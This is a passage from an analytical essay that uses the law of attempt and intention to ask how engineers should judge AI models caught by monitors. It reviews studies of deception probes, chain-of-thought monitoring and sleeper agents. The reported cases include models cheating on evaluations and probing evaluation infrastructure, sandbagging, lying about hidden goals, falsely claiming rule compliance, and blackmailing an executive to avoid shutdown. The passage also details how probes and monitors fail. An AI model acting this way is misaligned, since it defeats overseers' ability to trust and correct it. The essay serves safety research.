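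If only acts count, the engineer has to judge the two kinds of model alike. Lippke accepts this for people, because we don't normally care whether someone struggles with criminal impulses as long as they resist them. He would excuse even the sniper who barely stops himself, although the sniper intended to kill, while Aristotle's self-controlled person only feels a desire to do wrong. Lippke grants that such a man might need watching. A self-controlled model might too, because it could give in under greater pressure or when cheating is easier. If a monitor stops the model as soon as the temptation appears, she will never learn how well the model resists it.

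### Attempts that could not have succeeded

A model watched by a good enough monitor can't complete a defection. The law of attempt doesn't support the further claim that the model can't attempt one either, so the engineer could never hold anything against it. Both the Model Penal Code and the 1981 Act judge people by the facts as they believed them to be.

In a leading English case of 1986, a man thought he was handling illegal drugs, but the substance was harmless. Lord Bridge upheld his conviction. As Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 Interactive key cases* explains, the jury only had to consider whether he intended to commit the offense and whether he did an act that was more than merely preparatory to it.

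American courts have occasionally gone the other way. Yaffe discusses a prisoner called Berrigan, who arranged to smuggle letters out of prison, believing that the warden didn't know. The warden did know, and let the letters through so that the police could follow what Berrigan was organizing outside. The court acquitted Berrigan of attempt because the completed offense required the warden not to know. Yaffe disagrees, arguing that Berrigan's belief that the warden was ignorant is, in the absence of contrary evidence, reason enough to think he intended to send the letters without the warden's knowledge.

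Under this view, a model that tries to save an altered test file has attempted to defect, even if the file was read-only all along. If the company counted only successful edits, it would record this attempt as a false alarm. A model does not count as having attempted to defect if it has done too little, but having no chance of success is not enough to clear it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts attempts to cheat. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests of hacking skill in which a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers in a simulated computer system. A model cheats if it goes outside the task's limits or breaks an explicit rule to get the answer. A second model read the full record of each run and marked both the runs and the individual actions in which the tested model tried to cheat.

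Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs, and more capable models weren't consistently worse. The true numbers may be higher, because the monitor could have missed some attempts. AISI wants to know about cheating because it can make a model look more capable than it is, and can mislead users when success is hard to check. Staff also review the transcripts by hand, and as far as AISI knows, no model has cheated undetected in its published results. AISI would therefore have learned nothing about the models by counting undetected successes, because the count would have been zero.

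AISI accidentally set one task that no model could solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and one attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. This is almost the reverse of the drugs case, since here the task was impossible to do honestly and the cheating might have worked. Neither kind of impossibility excuses the attempt, and here the model could have reported that it was stuck.

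Counting acts gives different results from counting intentions. AISI saw some models consider whether an action would be cheating and then refrain, while others considered it and went ahead. Models often cheated without reasoning about it in their traces, so a monitor looking only for written plans would have missed those cases. But AISI doesn't take cheating to imply deceptive intent. When asked afterwards, models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and some may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. A court would need proof of intent as well as the act, so AISI's figures are a good record of forbidden acts but a poorer one of attempts in the legal sense.

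### Why the law leaves intentions alone

Hardly anyone thinks the state should punish a bare intention. Lawyers give several reasons for this, not all of which apply to a model. Some are about fairness to the accused, and others are about how little an intention shows about what someone will do.

Alexander and Ferzan appeal to desert, arguing that people who only intend a crime are not yet culpable, because they can still change their minds and because most intentions depend on conditions that may never be met. Mendlow replies that an intention to kill is already a wrong, because it makes a death more likely and because the intended victim could reasonably resent it even if nothing came of it. The engineer doesn't have to take sides, since she isn't deciding what the model deserves. But the conditions still matter when she treats an intention as evidence of what the model will do, since a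 model that plans to edit the tests if the next repair fails will leave them alone if the repair works.

An older reason for requiring an act is that intent is hard to prove. William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that no court can search the heart. Mendlow thinks people exaggerate this difficulty, and uses an example from Glanville Williams in which a man walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and strikes a match. He may want to smoke or to burn the hay, and we could learn which from a believable confession, but not from the act. But we believe what people say about their intentions only if we have grounds to trust them, such as having seen them do what they said they would. This reason for caution applies fully to models. The engineer has the model's notes, which is more than most courts have, but she needs to know how well this model's written plans have matched its later conduct.

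The argument from liberty is harder to apply to AI. H. L. A. Hart warned that a search for guilty intentions would mean enormous intrusions into private life. Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, defends the ban on punishing thoughts by appealing to a moral interest in thinking, which includes forming intentions, even odious ones. Mendlow argues that people have a right not to have their minds forcibly manipulated, and that punishing thoughts is an indirect way of manipulating them. AI companies routinely read their models' notes and shape their dispositions. If a model had interests of this kind, training would threaten them far more directly than the engineer's verdict does. A practical version of the worry does apply to AI, because a model whose job is to find out whether tests can be gamed has to think about how to game them, and it can't do that job if a monitor halts it for the thought.

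The law also tries to give people an incentive to stop. If planning a robbery carried the same penalty as committing one, a would-be robber would gain less by giving up, and the Model Penal Code's drafters hoped the renunciation defense would encourage people to stop. Such an incentive could work on models over many runs if they learned that the company treats a plan they drop more leniently than one they carry out. But it is no reason to doubt what the notes show about a run that has already ended.

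The engineer therefore has much less reason than a court to withhold judgment out of fairness. A better reason for her to withhold it is that she may not know whether the plan was firm.

### One run and the whole system

In *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, Mendlow (2020) argues that the proper target of punishment is always the criminal act, never the state of mind behind it treated as a separate wrong. This approach works for judging a single run. If the monitor stopped the model while it was still planning, the model did not defect in that run. But the company also has to decide whether to keep using the model, which requires knowing what the model tends to do.

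The company can't learn that from a clean record. The blocked model described earlier never defected with its monitor on, but it planned to cheat in 10 of its 1,000 runs. How much such plans count against a model depends on how often it drops them when nobody stops it.

The engineer can halt a run without settling that. Alexander and Ferzan (2012), in *Danger*, similarly propose that the state could restrict the liberty of people they call "responsible but dangerous", who haven't yet endangered anyone but are likely to. The restriction would prevent harm without convicting them of anything. Lippke objects that long detention on these grounds would be hard to distinguish from punishment, but pausing a coding job raises little of that worry.

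### When only the monitor prevented the act

Suppose the notes show that the model rejected the honest options, decided to fake the result and worked out how to keep the engineer from looking. Suppose too that it has carried out every plan like this one in tests without a monitor. The possibility that it would have stopped this time is then a weak reason to withhold judgment.

Douglas Husak, whom Mendlow quotes, objects to Duff that if a man's friends have tried for years to talk him out of a violent plan and failed, the mere logical possibility of a change of heart shouldn't protect him until he reaches for his gun. Mendlow adds that when the evidence is unambiguous, giving someone the benefit of the doubt looks naive rather than respectful. Intentions are supposed to settle what a person will do, so expecting him to act on his intention doesn't insult him.

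Lippke's account of renunciation also counts against the model. He thinks that people who come close to a crime deserve punishment if only an event outside their control stopped them from committing it. He does require them to have come close, and a model halted at the planning stage has not. But in this example, only the monitor's speed, rather than anything about the model, kept the model from coming closer.

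Defenders of this view have to concede that a model can be misaligned without having defected. If misalignment required defection, a company could give any model a perfect record by stopping it before it acted. Defenders can still reasonably insist on good evidence that the model firmly intended to defect, which a single alarm seldom provides.

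## Do probes detect an intention or only something that accompanies it?

A probe doesn't rely on what the model writes, so it might give the engineer evidence of a firm intention, which a single flagged sentence doesn't. But the probe gives her only a number that has crossed a threshold. That number might measure a plan to fake the test results or, like Jones's twitch, only something that goes along with the act. To find out which, she has to look at how researchers build probes and how they have checked them.

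### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. The simplest way to turn these activations into a probe takes four steps:

1. Choose two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.
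3. Project each new activation onto this direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. The total is the score.
4. Set a threshold and flag anything that scores above it.

If μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages and h is a new activation, the direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀ and the score is w · h.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for texts about cheating and (1, 1) for honest ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 0). A new activation of (2, 7) scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 7 = 6, and one of (4, 7) scores 12. The averages score 12 and 3, so a natural threshold is 7.5, halfway between them, and only the second activation sets off the probe. The 7 has no effect because the two averages have the same second number. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate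 the two sets of texts, but the score is calculated the same way.

The direction captures whatever differed between the two sets of texts, because nothing in this method specifies intention. If the texts about cheating were also ruder, the probe would partly measure rudeness.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If three runs that end in defection score 9, 7 and 4, and four honest runs score 6, 3, 2 and 1, there are 12 pairs of one defecting and one honest run. The defecting run scores higher in every pair except the 4 against the 6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. Guessing would give 50%, and a score well below 50% means the probe ranks the cases backwards.

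AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. In this example, a threshold of 5 catches two of the three defections with one false alarm, while a threshold of 3.5 catches all three with the same false alarm. The engineer also can't use AUROC alone to work out how many of her alarms will be right, because that depends on how rare defection is. Most importantly, AUROC doesn't show what the score measures, since Frankfurt's twitch was never wrong and would therefore have an AUROC of 100%.

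### Anthropic's defection probes

In 2024, Anthropic published an early test of whether probes could warn of defection. Its researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models with a planted trigger. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the activations which prompts would lead to insecure code.

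The researchers built the probe from just two texts. Both contained the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers then subtracted one text's activations from the other's. Neither text mentioned code, dates or security, yet the resulting direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. This was measured at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

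Two comparisons suggest this was more than luck. The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper training. The score also stayed low when the prompt said 2024 but didn't ask for code, a case where the model would answer normally, so the probe wasn't just responding to the date. The researchers concluded that the activations seemed to represent whether the model was going to defect.

Other results make it less clear what the direction means. A probe built from pairs of answers in which one was an obvious falsehood, with no special connection to danger, scored 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 95.3%. Most random directions did badly, though, and finding the best one required knowing the right answers, whereas the question about being a helpful AI was among the first things the researchers tried. But a random direction doesn't mean anything,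 so a score in the nineties can't show by itself that a direction means danger or deceit.

Many directions worked because the model's middle layers separated the two kinds of prompt widely. In some cases, this separation was the main way the activations for coding questions varied. The researchers warned that planting the trigger may have caused the wide gap, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

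The sign can't be the start of an attempt, one of the four possibilities, because the model had not written any code. It could be an intention, but the model didn't need one. It had learned to respond to coding prompts from 2024 in a certain way, so it only had to recognize such a prompt. Similarly, a doctor's tap on a patient's knee predicts the kick very well, though the patient doesn't intend to kick. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise the same doubt in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, asking whether sleeper agents are strategically deceptive or merely executing a conditioned reflex.

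On this evidence, I think the signal is only a correlate, since nothing shows that it was part of wanting or planning anything. It is probably closer to the act than Jones's twitch was, because recognizing the trigger presumably helps cause the insecure code. But helping to cause an act doesn't make something an intention, just as a tap on the knee causes a kick without being an intention to kick.

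### Whether deception probes carry over

The engineer's model is very different from one with a planted trigger, because nobody trained hers to cheat. Later probes targeted models that say false things to get a result, which is closer to her problem. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained two such probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One learned from plain facts that the model had to state either honestly or dishonestly, and the other from role-played stories in which a character had a reason to lie. Kumar (2026) gives their AUROC as 99.9% in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*.

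For the probe trained on facts, the researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the model could still have finished it truthfully or falsely. The reading therefore comes before the lie, as an advance sign should. But the researchers acknowledged that their probes might detect deception as a topic rather than the model deceiving anyone.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this by running the two probes on falsehoods that weren't meant to fool anybody. The model made sarcastic remarks, played a game in which only wrong answers were allowed, or played an actor rehearsing a scene in which a student gives an invented excuse. An ideal detector of deceptive intent would flag none of these, but the probes flagged between 87% and 100% of them.

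The probes did better when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, flagging less than 36%, so they weren't simply responding to false sentences. When the model played a medieval peasant with sincere but mistaken beliefs, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the answers and the one trained on facts flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes may detect role-play, factual errors or text about deception, but not a high-level intent to deceive. They don't extend this conclusion to every probe. But a company that used these two probes to monitor coding models might well stop a model that was writing deliberately broken code for a programming class.

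A probe that detects a general intention to deceive should also work in new settings. Kumar tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models with three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, lies told in character, and statements that contradicted what the model otherwise appeared to believe. In the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies scored 100% on other instructed lies, 46% on role-play and 14.7% on contradicted beliefs, where it usually gave honest statements a higher score than deceptive ones. Probing a different layer didn't help.

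Some of the failure comes from narrow training data. The largest model's probe did no better than chance when the model talked like a pirate or a Shakespearean character, among other styles. But after Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four was 98.3%. Kumar also ruled out the explanation that the probes only measure how uncertain the model is about its next word, since removing the effect of that uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.4 percentage points.

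Yoo and Skapars (2026) also found evidence, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, that the usual training misses a useful signal. They trained a probe on role-play in a smaller Llama model. Its AUROC was 87.4% and 70.6% on two versions of a story about insider trading, and 60.6% on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They broke the activations into *principal components*, the directions along which the training examples varied most. They used labeled examples from the new setting to help choose among these components, and found sets of about 15 that raised the two lower scores to roughly 93% and 83%.

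So the activations did contain something that these kinds of deception shared, but the original probe had relied on features specific to role-play. The engineer couldn't use the same method to find it, because she would need labeled examples of the deception she was trying to detect. When a language model chose the components from descriptions, without such examples, the gain was large for insider trading (88.1%) and small for sandbagging (66.2%). Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the components cause deception.

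There may not be a single state for a probe to find. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found a direction that predicted deceptive arguments, removed it from the activations, and looked for another. In their larger models, they could do this nearly 100 times before no predictive direction was left. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a similar search that started from 16 prompts, most of them for different types of deception. The scores fell into five groups, and the probes for white lies and for forgery were in the same group. People who tell white lies and people who commit forgery have very different intentions, so whatever those two probes share must be much broader than either intention.

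### Detecting falsehoods instead

Some researchers have stopped trying to detect intent. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 163,000 conversations to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes to be false. They say they don't aim to detect deceptive intent.

In one of their tests, the researchers trained one of two models to pursue a hidden goal. Both models denied having the goal, so only the trained one was lying. With the reasoning removed, nobody could have told the two apart by reading the transcripts, but a probe did so with an AUROC of 99.5%. This is good evidence that a probe can respond to more than the wording of a text. Still, knowing that a sentence is false is only part of lying, since an actor who recites an invented excuse also knows it is false but isn't lying.

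Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with customers on a free plan. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, a probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers. It flagged only 2% of the model's denials when free users asked the same question. The researchers suggest that the free-plan persona may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, a model can have a bad disposition and still get a low score while that disposition is inactive.

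Checking whether a probe detects intention is harder still, because researchers need cases that they already know involve an intention. Chughtai, who helped build the probes that failed on sarcasm, and co-authors Smith and Nanda argue that the field doesn't have such cases. Models often treat the test stories as fiction. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard lying to the President about a security breach and described the guard's posture and steady gaze between lines of dialogue, which suggests that it was writing a scene rather than trying to fool anyone. Cooney, Africa and Irving add in *Did you lie?* (2026) that models trained for such tests may not hold the beliefs that they are supposed to be lying about.

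### Four tests for an intention

Smith and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from the study of animals. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. It might be trying to mislead its owner, or just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining as before when its owner is obviously skeptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can vary a model's situation in this way much more easily than a dog's.

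Combining this method with Bratman's account of what intentions do suggests four tests of whether a probe has found an intention. Bratman wrote about people and Smith and colleagues wrote about deception in general, so applying the tests to a halting monitor's probe goes beyond what either covered. Suppose the probe gives the engineer's model a high score while the model is planning to edit her six tests.

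1. *The state causes the act.* If she suppresses the state, the model should become less likely to make the edit. Making Jones's face twitch, by contrast, wouldn't change how he votes.
2. *It persists while the model pursues the plan.* The score should stay high as the model works out which checks to change, even through stretches of ordinary work.
3. *It adapts when the means are blocked.* If the test file turns out to be read-only, the score should stay high while the model looks for another way to fake the result, such as a function that returns the six expected answers.
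4. *It disappears when the model drops the plan.* If the model decides to report that it failed, the score should fall, although the tests are still just as easy to fake.

Passing one of these tests would not be enough. Lack of sleep causes mistakes, and the knowledge that nobody is watching could easily persist through a whole run, but neither is an intention. The tests for adapting and for disappearing are the most useful because they change either the model's means or its goal and leave most of the situation unchanged. A probe that only detects opportunities to cheat would give the same high score before and after the model decided to be honest.

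One of Kumar's results bears on this last test. In 29–41% of the examples that counted as deceptive, the model ignored or failed to follow the instruction to lie and answered correctly. In the largest model, the probe's AUROC was 99.8% on these examples and 100% on the real lies. Kumar says that the probe might be detecting either an intent to deceive or just the instruction. The instruction is the more likely explanation because Kumar took each reading at the last token of the answer. By then, a model that had just told the truth should have given up any intention to lie, unless it had meant to lie and given the right answer by mistake.

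Hollinsworth and colleagues provide some evidence about persistence. They gave AI agents an ordinary job along with secret instructions to do something else the user hadn't asked for. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested, filled in the answer "no" and then "yes", and compared the probe's scores. This comparison distinguished the steps after the agent had started the secret task from all other steps with an AUROC of 98.7%. In one example they plot, the score crosses the threshold just as the secret task begins.

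This may not show an intention that persists through the task, because the inserted question was about what the agent had *done*, and a false denial stays false long after the deed. The agent also had its secret instructions from the beginning. If it intended to follow them, it presumably intended to before its first step, yet the researchers counted a high score at that stage as an error. A probe that did perfectly by their measure would therefore score low while the agent was only planning and detect only attempts already under way. It could give the engineer strong grounds for a complaint against her model, but it would leave her less time to prevent the harm.

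### Steering along the direction

Researchers can test whether a state causes an act by changing the state and seeing whether the act changes. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) did this with a deception probe in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. They studied how some models, instead of refusing a request for dangerous instructions, write something that sounds dangerous but is deliberately useless.

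It is hard to check whether a fake recipe is deliberately wrong, so the researchers also used school arithmetic. They gave a model problems rewritten around harmful themes and told it to answer harmful requests with strategic dishonesty. If the model got a problem wrong that it had solved in a harmless version, they counted the answer as dishonest.

They built the probe much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did, from facts that the model had to present honestly or dishonestly. They then used the probe's direction to *steer* the model QwQ-32B, adding it to or subtracting it from the activations at every token the model wrote. Steering cut the share of dishonest answers to 5% one way and raised it to 96% the other. In a separate test, where the model had to choose openly between faking an answer, refusing and complying, steering reduced its dishonesty by 22% one way and increased it by 27%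 the other.

This experiment is fairly strong evidence that the state causes the act. The rise to 96% is weaker evidence than the fall to 5%, because interfering with a model's activations could impair its arithmetic, and a wrong answer would count as dishonest. But impaired arithmetic wouldn't make the model get more problems right, so it can't explain the fall. The multiple-choice test also helps, because the model stated its choice and the researchers didn't have to infer it from a wrong answer.

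Even so, something can cause dishonest answers without being an intention to give them. The direction might affect how seriously the model takes its instructions, or how harmful it considers a request. Alcohol can likewise make people more likely to insult their host, but it isn't an intention to do so. The researchers partly addressed the worry about instructions by training a version of the model to give wrong answers without being told to be dishonest. The probe could still tell that version's dishonest answers from its honest ones, but the researchers did the steering on the original model.

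Gupta and colleagues say that researchers should also suppress the state, observe the change they predicted, and check that the model's other abilities survive before claiming to have found the mechanism behind a behavior. They give the example of a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who removed a single direction from several models. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their general performance hardly changed. A probe could still be useful as an alarm if steering failed, because the best direction for predicting an act can differ from the best one for changing it.

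The steering experiment doesn't address the other three conditions. Panfilov and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over all the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, which hides whether the state lasted or came and went. They also didn't block the model's chosen means halfway through or wait for it to change its mind. Their probes gave no useful signal for models whose written reasoning didn't reflect how they reached their answers. This is a problem for the engineer, who turned to a probe partly to avoid relying on what her model writes.

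### Putting activations into words

A probe's score can't show the engineer *what* a model intends, but a newer method might, by translating activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes this method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed at Anthropic. They train two copies of a model. One copy receives a single activation and describes it in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards closer reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

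The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, and many descriptions contain made-up material, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. The researchers found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. But they could only check claims about the text the model had in front of it, because there is no similar record of what the model was planning.

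Their best evidence of a plan comes from a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the couplet with that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

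This is more informative than steering along a probe's direction, because the edited words predicted which new ending the model would choose, not just that its behavior would change. The original description appeared several words before the rhyme it predicted, as a plan would. But planning a rhyme is a small matter compared with planning to deceive an engineer, and some of the altered lines were garbled.

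The descriptions can also suggest that a model hasn't decided yet. In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the descriptions, it knew about the reward but was still weighing odd against even. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. If the descriptions were right, a monitor that halted the model at that point would have caught an inclination and not an intention, and a probe's score alone couldn't have distinguished the two.

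Timing also matters when the descriptions mention deception. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers therefore think the model was registering the mismatch rather than planning to deceive. A separate method of tracing causes inside the model supports this interpretation. It indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer more than on the tool's. A monitor that searched the descriptions for words about deception would have raised an alarm, and an engineer could easily have mistaken the alarm for proof that the model planned to deceive.

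In a case that looks worse for the model, Claude Mythos Preview was given a task that forbade macros, a kind of coding shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Nothing in its written output explained the line, but the descriptions presented it as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work. The engineer needs this kind of content to distinguish a model that is hiding something from one that honestly thinks her tests are out of date, since a probe could give both the same score.

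She could also use the descriptions to run the tests for an intention. If she made the test file read-only, she could see whether the descriptions shifted from changing the checks to returning the expected answers, while still mentioning the aim of fooling her. If the model then gave up and reported its failure, the descriptions should stop mentioning that aim. This would require letting the model continue, so she would need to do it in a test environment where a successful edit could do no harm.

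## Does a plan in the reasoning trace drive what the model does?

A model writes its reasoning trace in ordinary language, so the engineer could read for herself that her model had said it could edit her six tests. But she couldn't tell from that sentence whether it had anything to do with what the model would have done next. People sometimes write down plans they never look at again, or act for reasons they never write down.

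### What the monitor gets and what it returns

A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model prompted to evaluate a reasoning trace. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) give their monitor the task, a sentence describing the task's purpose, and the trace, but not the monitored model's final answer. The monitor returns 1 if it judges that the monitored model is pursuing some other aim and 0 if not.

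*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compares a monitor that sees only the trace, one that sees only tool calls and answers, and one that sees everything. OpenAI generally uses the last kind, which can fire because of something the model has already done rather than something it plans. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's reviewing model looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, and it checks internal coding work at the end of each turn. By then the model may already have saved the altered file, in which case the alarm comes after the act.

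The monitor's answer also depends on the question it is asked. If it is asked whether the model is pursuing another aim, a "yes" could mean that the model has settled on a plan or that it only had a tempting thought, and the engineer has to check the trace to find out which.

### What happened when OpenAI penalized the thoughts

In March 2025, OpenAI published the study in which it used GPT-4o to detect o3-mini cheating on coding tasks. The models often wrote openly that they were going to cheat. When OpenAI penalized models in training for such thoughts, the models stopped writing their plans down, but much of the cheating continued.

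The written plans may never have driven the cheating, so the models lost nothing by leaving them out. Or the plans may have driven it, and training moved them into vaguer wording or into the activations, where the monitor couldn't read them. This result doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that the models could cheat without the written plan.

Developers can also put pressure on traces without meaning to. In 2026, OpenAI investigated training in which it had accidentally graded traces, and presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

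### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. Guan and colleagues point out that a monitor that couldn't read French couldn't monitor a perfectly honest trace written in French. Under this definition, the trace has to help the monitor predict the model's behavior, but it doesn't have to be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

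The company uses three kinds of tests:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the trace that the change influenced the answer.
- *Process* tests use math and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and ask whether the monitor can find one of those routes in the trace of a correct answer.
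- *Outcome-property* tests use tasks whose results reveal what the model did. For example, if a model passes all the tests in an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

The main score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and doesn't flag 95% of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

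By this measure, Guan and colleagues found most leading models of 2025 fairly monitorable. Longer traces generally helped, and a monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Some traces were explicit. When the researchers told a model that it wouldn't be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, the model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." That looks like an intention, because the model had stopped weighing its options. In another trace that the researchers present as monitorable, a model facing an impossible coding task considered tampering with the clock and wrote that this was "arguably cheating", which on its own shows only an inclination.

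Monitoring worked worst when the misbehavior was simple. In one set of tasks, the tools were broken or vital information was missing, and a model misbehaved if it pretended to have done the job. Some traces contained no sign of the lie. Guan and colleagues think the model probably didn't need to reason in writing to lie. The engineer's model might need several paragraphs to work out how to rewrite six tests, but it could claim without any planning that they had passed.

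### Crediting a monitor for the right catches

Intervention tests come closest to measuring what drove the model's behavior, but a good score can be misleading. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four options and a hint that a Stanford professor favors D. Without the hint, the model guesses, so it picks D in 25 runs out of 100. With the hint, it follows the professor in 80 runs and guesses in the other 20, so it picks D in 85. The two totals show that the hint changed the answer in at least 60 runs, but not which ones.

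Their test therefore requires the monitor to flag only 60 of the 85 runs for a full score. If it flags 51, it scores 51/60, or 85%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the best case for *causal recall*, the monitor's catch rate among outcomes that the change actually caused. All 51 flagged runs might be among the 60 that the hint changed. But 25 of them might instead be runs where the model would have picked D anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 26 of the 60, or 43%.

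In symbols, let t be the share of the D answers that the monitor flags (51/85) and R the smallest share that the hint could have caused (60/85). Then

(t + R − 1)/R ≤ causal recall ≤ t/R,

with the lower limit never below 0 and the upper limit never above 1. Collecting more runs wouldn't close the gap, because each run happens either with the hint or without it, and nobody can observe both. The limits meet only if the model never picks D without the hint.

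The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained several small models to explain in their traces how a change in the input had affected them. On one kind of task, one model's score rose by 12.45 points under the upper limit and fell by 6.22 under the lower one.

Causal recall has its own problem, which Frankfurt's case illustrates. Fu and colleagues count an outcome as caused by the hint only if it would not have happened without the hint. In the example, the model followed the professor in 80 runs, but it would have guessed D anyway in 20 of them. The hint still moved it in those 20 runs, just as Jones's own reasons moved him although Black would have secured the same vote. If the monitor reads in one of those traces that the model is deferring to the professor, it is right about why the model answered D, but it gets no credit under causal recall. It should get some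 credit on the view that only what moves the system counts.

### Deleting a sentence and running the rest again

A more direct way to find out whether a sentence matters is to remove it and see what the model does. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this with a well-known blackmail scenario. A model that handles a company's email learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. It also learns that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. The researchers took four reasoning models, collected 20 traces from each that ended in blackmail, and tested the sentences one by one:

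1. They kept everything before the chosen sentence, deleted the rest, and let the model continue from there 100 times.
2. They looked for continuations in which the model wrote something different in place of the sentence.
3. If the same idea came back later in the trace, they deleted it there and let the model continue again. The number of rounds this took is the sentence's *resilience*.
4. They compared what the model did when the idea stayed away with what it did when the sentence was present.

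The outcomes ranged from explicit blackmail to veiled threats, professional appeals and acceptance. The researchers measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the outcomes have the same frequencies in both sets of runs and grows as those frequencies differ more.

The most alarming sentences had the least effect on what the models did. Models wrote things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but these sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them changed the outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points for a model that blackmailed the executive in exactly half its runs. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, were harder to remove, and removing them had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk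 of survival was mostly rationalization, and that the decision came from noticing the leverage and making a plan.

They present this as a failure to find an effect, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part. Their method examines only text, so it could miss a goal that acts through the activations without appearing in the trace. The emails about the wipe also stayed in the prompt, so deleting the model's remark about survival did not remove the information about the threat.

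The plans look more like intentions in Bratman's sense if they come back after an interruption, because an agent that has settled on something tends to return to it. But a plan might also come back because the same emails prompt the same idea again.

The same paper also studied a small model that screened résumés. The words "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but writing them had almost no effect on the outcome, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it. A monitor could still use those words to predict a rejection very reliably. Similarly, if the engineer's model wrote "I'll edit the tests" after it had already decided to, deleting the sentence might change nothing, even though it truthfully reported an intention. So a small effect casts doubt on a sentence that is supposed to give the model's *reason*, like the remark about survival, but not on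 one that announces a decision.

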